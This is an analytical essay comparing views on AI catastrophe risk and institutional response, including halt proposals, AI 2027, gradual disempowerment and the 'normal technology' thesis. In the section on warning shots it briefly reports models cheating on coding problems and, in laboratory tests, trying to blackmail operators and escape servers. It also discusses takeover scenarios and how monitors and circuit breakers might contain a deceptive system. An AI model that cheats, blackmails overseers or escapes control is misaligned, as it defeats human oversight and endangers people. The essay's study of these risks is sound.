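Rival states have restrained dangerous technologies before, which is an obvious objection to this case. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this precedent themselves. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that the world has gone eighty years without the large-scale nuclear war that many experts predicted. They think countries race towards superintelligence only because their leaders misunderstand what they would win. A reckless leader might gamble on a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but nobody would race towards certain death.

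This makes the race look less inevitable, but it requires leaders to believe something that most experts don't. A leader who trusts even the LEAP panel's 10% forecast for rapid progress is much closer to the gambler's position than to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, a country that stays out of the race still faces the risk and gives up the prize. Scher and colleagues reply that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far smaller risks. That's a good reason for all the countries to stop together, but it doesn't settle whether one country should stop if the others won't.

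The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it appears. The great powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons but kept their own, whereas a halt to superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up the technology too.

### How much a scenario can show

A detailed scenario isn't a forecast, and a long one is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If each of a scenario's ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their own scenario guesswork. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped it and started again many times.

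Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains its purpose in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people had predicted some sort of AI takeover, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. A worked example lets critics say which step they don't believe.

Even if one story is improbable, its ending may not be, because other events could also lead there. The memo might never leak, or the committee might vote to pause while a rival carries on. *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 at all, so its story, in which Agent-4 is caught, is more hopeful in this respect than it might have been. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* goes further, calling the race ending the only realistic path and criticizing the other ending for its "wildly optimistic miracles".

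Still, the 6–4 vote is fictional. It illustrates how a government could fail after a clear warning, but it isn't evidence that a real committee would vote that way, even if the details make it feel convincing.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Institutions often become good at safety by failing first. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how NASA responded to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. The US aviation regulator investigates every crash in similar detail and keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

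Yudkowsky and Soares see two reasons why investigating failures and fixing their causes won't work for superintelligence. Developers don't understand their systems well enough to trace a failure to its cause, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. And if a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody would be left to investigate.

Many people reply that weaker systems would cause smaller disasters first, so the danger would become visible in stages. The LEAP experts' forecasts of smaller AI disasters fit this view. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems will misbehave. Models have already cheated on coding problems, and in laboratory tests they have tried to blackmail their operators and escape from their servers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". Each case was easy to dismiss because the setting was contrived or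 the behaviour was rare, and a slightly worse version next year won't be newsworthy.

They also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster. An AI that humanity can survive fighting is probably far from superintelligent, so people would take the disaster as a warning about something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they urgently needed to build better AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post, adds that a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while barely slowing AI development, which would use up the time left to act.

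Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Some experts had worried for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and after 2020 many scientists thought that a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares thought even a remote chance of this should have led to a ban on the riskiest work, but in August 2025 they found it continuing largely unrestricted. The example shows that millions of deaths may not be enough to produce a fairly modest precaution. It is less clear what would have happened if everyone had agreed on the cause, since the aviation example suggests that institutions can respond very well when they know what went wrong.

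The claims that institutions are slow and that no clear warning will come are independent, though people often conflate them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both but argue for them separately. In *AI 2027*, the warning is on the front page of a newspaper, and gradual disempowerment could be visible for years, yet in both cases the response still fails. Even a very capable government could fail if no warning came and it had decided to wait for one.

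If a serious AI accident quickly led to strict and effective rules, the claim that institutions are slow would look much weaker, but a more capable system could still give no such warning. The early evidence on how quickly institutions act is mixed. After the public warnings of September 2026, Common Dreams quoted a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. But a different Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Kokotajlo on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project, the research group he leads.

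The claims also require different preparations. A slow government can draft rules and train inspectors in advance, then put both to use when a warning comes. If no warning is coming, it has to act on theory and ambiguous laboratory results, which is much harder to justify to voters.

### Dependence on AI

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

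If AI did most work, employers and governments could ignore people more easily. Workers can't gain much by striking if their employer can run the business without them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. With automated police and surveillance, a government might also be able to stop protests before they began.

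In this account, governments cause the problem themselves by adopting AI, which makes sense at the time because it is cheaper, it gives them more control and rival states are doing the same. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws mean. The economy may be booming, which makes it hard for voters to see that they are losing influence. If they do notice and ask the government to protect their position, the companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. By then the government may be unable to carry out a response even if it agrees on one.

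Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out political resistance. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them. They also act on what they expect, as bank customers do when a rumour leads them to withdraw their money, so resistance to AI could begin well before AI can replace most workers.

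This is a serious gap, although Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance. They say that people and companies who hold out will lose to those who don't, and that protest gets harder as governments need people less. If both sides are right, timing matters a lot, because opposition has most force while employers and governments still need human workers. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, since he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict.

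The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues draw from it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. Most rich countries would also start out as democracies. But Norway still needs people to run its courts, police and ministries, so it can't show what would happen to a state that needs almost no people to run it.

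People can lose their influence through gradual disempowerment without anyone dying, so a low forecast probability of AI catastrophe is not evidence against it.

### The proposal for an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to do this, led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps in a computer. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that amount to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

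To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, because neither country would trust the other's word.

The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The halt might have to last for decades, until researchers had a long record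 of solving alignment problems.

If a country refused to comply, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these countries might eventually have to use military force, and cite the US strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a threat to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that the agreement's supporters also want to avoid. They hope to prevent this by making the threat unmistakable beforehand and by having the strongest countries on the same side.

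Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo's group proposes something less drastic in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly and share almost everything except the models themselves. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues called for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

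One can ask this of institutions while expecting them to fail. Kokotajlo argues that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. A campaign that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing when the stakes are this high. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 80% without a halt and 10% with one. If campaigning raises the chance of a halt from zero to 5%, it lowers the overall risk by 3.5 percentage points.

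Many of these writers also think that political will can change quickly. Scher and colleagues say it doesn't exist yet, but they expect leaders to act if they understand the danger. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI's bet that the public is tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case bluntly.

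In one respect, a ban on superintelligence would be easier for officials to enforce than ordinary regulation. A regulator who licensed superintelligence would have to judge whether a particular system was safe, which Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do. Inspectors enforcing a ban would mostly count chips and check what was running on them. But they would have to keep doing this for decades, in countries that distrust each other and under governments that hadn't signed the original agreement.

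## The case that society and government will adapt

Many optimists about AI risk expect AI to become very powerful but think people will manage it. The most influential version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed most of life, but over decades and under human control.

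Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of catastrophe and instead describe what they take to be the median outcome. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable basis for AI. However, describing the median outcome gives little information about unlikely ones. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance also thinks it probably won't happen, and could accept much of their account.

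### How AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a long chain of events separates a new AI capability from its effects on society. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product that uses them, and early adopters make simple apps with it. In the final stage, people and organisations adapt, and software might become extremely personalised.

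According to Narayanan and Kapoor, something slows AI down at every stage. New methods need suitable hardware, and researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, which is partly why they neglected neural networks for decades. Products have to be reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as the cars became safer.

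User numbers can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations take even longer to adapt. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

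Newer AI methods spread most slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A sepsis prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why people might be cautious about more complex systems. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already recognized.

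If AI spreads this slowly, a government that needs three years to pass a law may still have time. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument holds no matter how quickly AI methods improve, because they expect most of the benefits and risks to come from using AI rather than developing it.

### Control without perfect alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a superintelligence so powerful that nobody could correct its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by preventing a capable system from gaining that much power. They think people can do this because AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

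Many proposed safeguards for AI come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to order supplies could follow the principle of least privilege and give the agent access only to the accounts it needs. Auditors would test the agent before the company started using it and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software would alert an employee to unusual orders, and a circuit breaker would halt all purchases if spending passed a limit. If the agent malfunctioned, a fail-safe would stop it from ordering anything. These measures would limit the damage even if the agent's goals were slightly wrong.

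Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because they think that person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

They think companies will usually have good reasons to keep AI under control, and that regulators can create those reasons where the market doesn't. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, so companies have suffered less for neglecting safety, and regulators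 have been slow to act.

The social media example is important because competition rewards safety when everyone can see who caused a crash, but could reward the careless company if an AI system caused harm gradually or hid what it was doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. Such tests could fail if an AI system behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

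This answer is plausible if the supervisors and their tools are about as capable as the system they supervise. Pessimists expect the system to be much more capable, so the two sides disagree less about the value of audits and circuit breakers than about how capable a system these could contain. The essay also excludes military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to skip precautions and the most power to hide their mistakes.

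### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because the knowledge needed to build advanced AI is already widespread and training gets cheaper each year, so governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to keep restrictions working. If the restrictions then failed, perhaps because someone stole a model, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

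Those who expect society and government to adapt prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Most of its defences don't depend on controlling the AI model. A thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email as a marketer, so the model has no basis for refusing, but an email filter can block the message and a trained employee can ignore it. Governments can guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to dangerous materials.

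*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, divides measures for adapting to AI into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it when it happens, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted fraud, criminal penalties could deter some thieves, a bank could delay suspicious transfers, and an insurer could repay the victims. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. These steps are close to the detection, agreement and execution that make up institutional capacity.

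In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. A few leading companies usually reach a capability first, and others follow as costs fall. During that time, governments and companies can study the danger and strengthen their defences.

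The buffer between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its public availability may be short. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If hospitals need two years to secure their computers and the buffer lasts six months, they have to begin eighteen months before anyone demonstrates the capability. The buffer would then mainly help them finish work already under way.

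Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts their economic argument but thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary government powers. They concede that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers. A criminal can start using a new tool immediately, even if a hospital may take years to reorganise around it.

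Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they became an important part of defence, because software makers can search their own code more thoroughly than outsiders can. But the early internet was much less secure, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

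The best-known optimists about adaptation don't have much faith in the US government, and call its work on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with an executive order. So these optimists recommend a strategy that demands a lot of a government they consider bad at carrying it out. Partial resilience can still help, since a hospital that secures its network is safer even if the next one does nothing. But partial measures help much less against a contagious pathogen, because a single gap in screening could start an outbreak.

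Resilience also conflicts directly with the international halt proposed by Scher and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading powerful AI widely would make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one were possible, but they say that concentrating it in a few hands would make ordinary abuses of power worse. Both camps can still support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, which are useful whichever camp is right.

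### The harms they expect

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI, if it is a normal technology, to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies did, perhaps including large job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and the erosion of democracy. They note that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation to crowded new cities. They consider these risks from AI far more important than a machine takeover, though unlikely to be existential.

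This list overlaps with what Kulveit and colleagues fear from gradual disempowerment. The main difference is whether people could recover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human labour to remain valuable because people will move to tasks that nobody has yet automated. Workers would then keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### How the predictions have fared

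The prediction of slow economic change has held up best so far. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's evidence, by May 2026 US growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. In November, the newsletter How to Think About Technology described people's uptake of generative AI as so ordinary that it was boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

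But the pessimists didn't predict an economic upheaval by 2026 either. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that both camps expect AI to behave mostly like a normal tool until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, so an ordinary economy before then fits both views. Both also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

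Evidence on whether AI can do AI research is more useful, because *AI 2027* predicts the acceleration there. Kapoor's team gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, says that the system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications, but committed to a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when a method failed. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored its work two out of six and one out of six.

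Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had their own work to compare it with, but a separate test gave a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

These results support the claim that AI can't yet replace researchers, but AI could still be speeding research up. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic came a few weeks after Owen and Bye's test. Even if an AI assistant can't choose a good research question, it can run experiments for a researcher who has one. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, although they failed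 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

Udinmwen also reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. This complicates the argument that AI will diffuse slowly. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for new buildings and retrained workers, but an AI company has expert staff and few outside rules, so it can use its own models as soon as they work. AI agents may also require less reorganisation than earlier technologies did, if they can operate the software that employees already use. Hospitals and courts could adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect while the companies building it adopt it very quickly.

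Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have since caught up with the best humans. A team of experts with good tools might still keep up with AI, and that is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. But the prediction was one of their few concrete tests of whether AI could far exceed human judgement, and it now looks less likely to hold.

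Their own position has also shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that self-improving AI wouldn't change the basic picture, because the main obstacles to its power lie outside the technology. A footnote added that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI was achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan was giving this exception more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI, causes a sharp break with the past. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview that month, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said that AI would eventually do any task that someone could specify precisely enough.

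In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a new research organisation whose aims include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change, but say these institutions need serious reform. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it makes the framework less reassuring than it was in 2025, because there is now an exception for the event that the pessimists expect.

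### Sleepwalk bias

Another argument for optimism is that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Stefan Schubert makes this argument in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) and calls the error sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K computer bug.

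Schubert suggests two causes of sleepwalk bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, and even the speaker may lose track of the difference. In the earlier multiplication, the bias raises people's estimate of the chance that the response fails, so someone with the bias could be right about the technology and still overestimate the risk of catastrophe.

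The evidence that the bias exists is thin because Schubert relied on cases he remembered. Commenters replied with counterexamples. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War but failed. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, but there were too few boats and many left with empty seats. One commenter pointed out that only a representative sample of past warnings could settle the question. Some predicted disasters may also never have been real dangers. If so, the fact that they didn't happen isn't evidence of how people respond to danger.

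A government could respond to an AI emergency with great energy and still fail because it has no inspectors, no legal authority and no way to shut the system down. The crew of the *Titanic* responded once the ship hit the iceberg, but the most important decision, how many lifeboats to carry, had already been made.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, people can't clearly see it coming, voters care more about immediate problems, the people who need to act are in conflict or each hope that someone else will bear the burden, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. Pessimists about AI would say that all of these apply. Optimists could answer that slow diffusion and smaller accidents would make the danger visible in time. Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to check whether a forecast accounts for people's responses, but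 it can't show that the response to AI will be good enough.

### A scenario without enough response

Critics made a similar complaint about *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI replaces many office workers, who then spend less. Companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI, which eliminates more jobs. US unemployment passes 10%, and the stock market falls 38% from its peak. Citrini presented this as a scenario rather than a prediction.

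The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that a lasting slump of this kind would require several unlikely conditions at once: much faster adoption of AI by companies, the replacement of nearly all the labour it affected, practically unlimited computing power, and no fiscal support from the government. The last condition is especially doubtful. When the pandemic shut down much of the US economy in March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion of relief within the month.

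Politicians in Citrini's memo do discuss ways to help displaced workers but don't agree in time, so it is a little unfair to say that the memo left out the response. But mass unemployment is close to the easiest kind of crisis for governments to respond to quickly. Officials can measure it every month, voters feel it directly, and governments already know how to send people money. None of these advantages would apply to an AI system that escaped human control, so rejecting Citrini's scenario gives little reason to reject the one in *AI 2027*.

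### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which builds on an essay by Schubert, points out that sometimes no prediction can be accurate, because publishing a forecast changes the true probability.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and they act only when a respected forecaster puts the chance at 10% or more. Any forecast of 10% or more would then lead governments to act and lower the true chance to 2%, while any forecast below 10% would leave it at 20%, so every number the forecaster could publish would be wrong.

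A forecast can influence governments and still be accurate if they respond gradually. Suppose the risk is 20% without action, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough effort to lower the risk by one point. A forecast of *p*% then produces a true risk of (20 − *p*)%, so a forecast of 10% is accurate. Conditional forecasts, such as 20% without action and 2% with it, avoid the problem altogether because both numbers remain correct whatever governments decide.

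When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the prediction may have been useless or it may have helped prevent the disaster. Telling these apart requires checking whether anybody acted on the prediction and whether the action made a difference. Without that check, a pessimist could excuse any failed forecast by claiming that the warning prevented the disaster.

Schubert warns that optimistic predictions may also defeat themselves. A forecaster might publish a 2% chance of catastrophe because they trust governments to act, and governments might then relax because the forecast is low. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The essay could still be right, but readers who take it as reassurance may feel less need to fund the audits, inspectors and emergency plans on which its optimism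 depends.

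## The view that the outcome depends on choices still to be made

Many laboratory leaders and scientists think AI will be very dangerous if companies and governments carry on as they are, and much less dangerous if they act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, probably the best known of them, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

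Hardly anyone would dispute that choices matter, which is a weakness of the position. Its holders can attribute any outcome, good or bad, to the choices people made. To make the view testable, they would have to say how large the risk is under each choice and how likely people are to make that choice. Most of their public statements leave out at least one of these estimates.

### What a 25% estimate includes

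At an Axios conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He attached no condition to the figure, so it seems to be an overall forecast that already includes whatever response he expects, though he didn't say what that response was.

According to Semafor, he argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI better than people at essentially everything could be two years away, and that disaster is plausible but not inevitable. AI systems might seize power, autocratic states might use them for repression, or individuals might use them to make biological weapons. His remedies include controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules. These address different dangers, so a government could adopt one and leave most of the risk in place.

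SiliconANGLE quotes Amodei describing the coming period as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In terms of the earlier multiplication, he treats the arrival of dangerous capabilities as close to certain and the success of the response as uncertain, so most of his 25% would come from the chance that the response fails.

The same 25% would mean something different if it assumed that companies and governments did nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that the normal effort they already make halves the risk, and that extra effort would halve it again.

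| What the 25% assumes | Risk with no effort | Risk with normal effort | Risk with extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Normal effort | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| An even chance of normal or extra effort | 67% | 33% | 17% |

Depending on what the forecaster assumed, the risk with normal effort would be 12.5%, 25% or 33%, and extra effort would lower it by anywhere from about 6 to 17 percentage points. The forecaster who already counts on some extra effort must think the technology is the most dangerous, because otherwise that expected effort would bring the overall figure below 25%.

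Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has been more explicit about the response. In a 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than 50% chance that AI or people using it would then attack humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. His overall estimate of about 20% fits these figures if the middle one is 80% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). That estimate already includes a 50% chance that the defence works, and would be 40% without any defence.

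Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, backed by over 30 countries and international organisations. In the 2026 edition, published in February, the experts assign no overall probability to catastrophe and recommend no particular policy. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so officials risk adopting useless rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. This dilemma is a reason to prepare several responses, but it doesn't show how much any of them would help.

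### Requests for the option to slow down

In 2026 the discussion turned to AI systems that do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats such an explosion as a possibility, as its title suggests. Its co-authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Anthropic had published its own report on the subject, *When AI Builds Itself*, on 4 June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as saying it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could catch up. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic thought this would require a global mechanism to make a slowdown credible among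 states and companies. Without one, less cautious developers could use the pause to catch up or get ahead.

So Anthropic wanted a pause to be possible, but thought it would be useful only if others paused too. The sentence contains no probability and no promise to stop. The coverage left out much of this. The headline on Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) said the company was urging a global pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the report as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

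In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time", but they gave no probability. They wanted governments and companies to be able to use these tools if a slowdown proved necessary. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

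The signatories were a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz adds that the share was much higher among the most prominent people. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers want the option to slow down, but it is poor evidence of what the average employee thinks, since people who didn't sign may still agree with it.

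By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This is a considerable change from January, when Quartz took him to be arguing that the prize was too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down. He now treats how fast AI advances as a choice too, which gives people another way to lower the risk.

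### What AI researchers favour

Support for slowing down extends beyond the people who signed the letter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How well this result represents the field depends on whom the organisers invited and how many of them answered. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond to a survey about restraining it.

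"Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want companies to spend an extra month on testing with people who want a worldwide ban. Respondents may have made different assumptions about whether rival companies and countries would slow down too.

Earlier answers were more divided. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it. The questions differ too much to show that opinion has shifted since then, and a person can reject maximum speed without wanting anyone to slow down.

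Wanting a slowdown also does not imply a fear of extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Most named everyday harms. A researcher could favour slower development because of fraud or job losses and still think AI catastrophe very unlikely.

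### Why nobody wants to slow down first

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. AI companies have not slowed down, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

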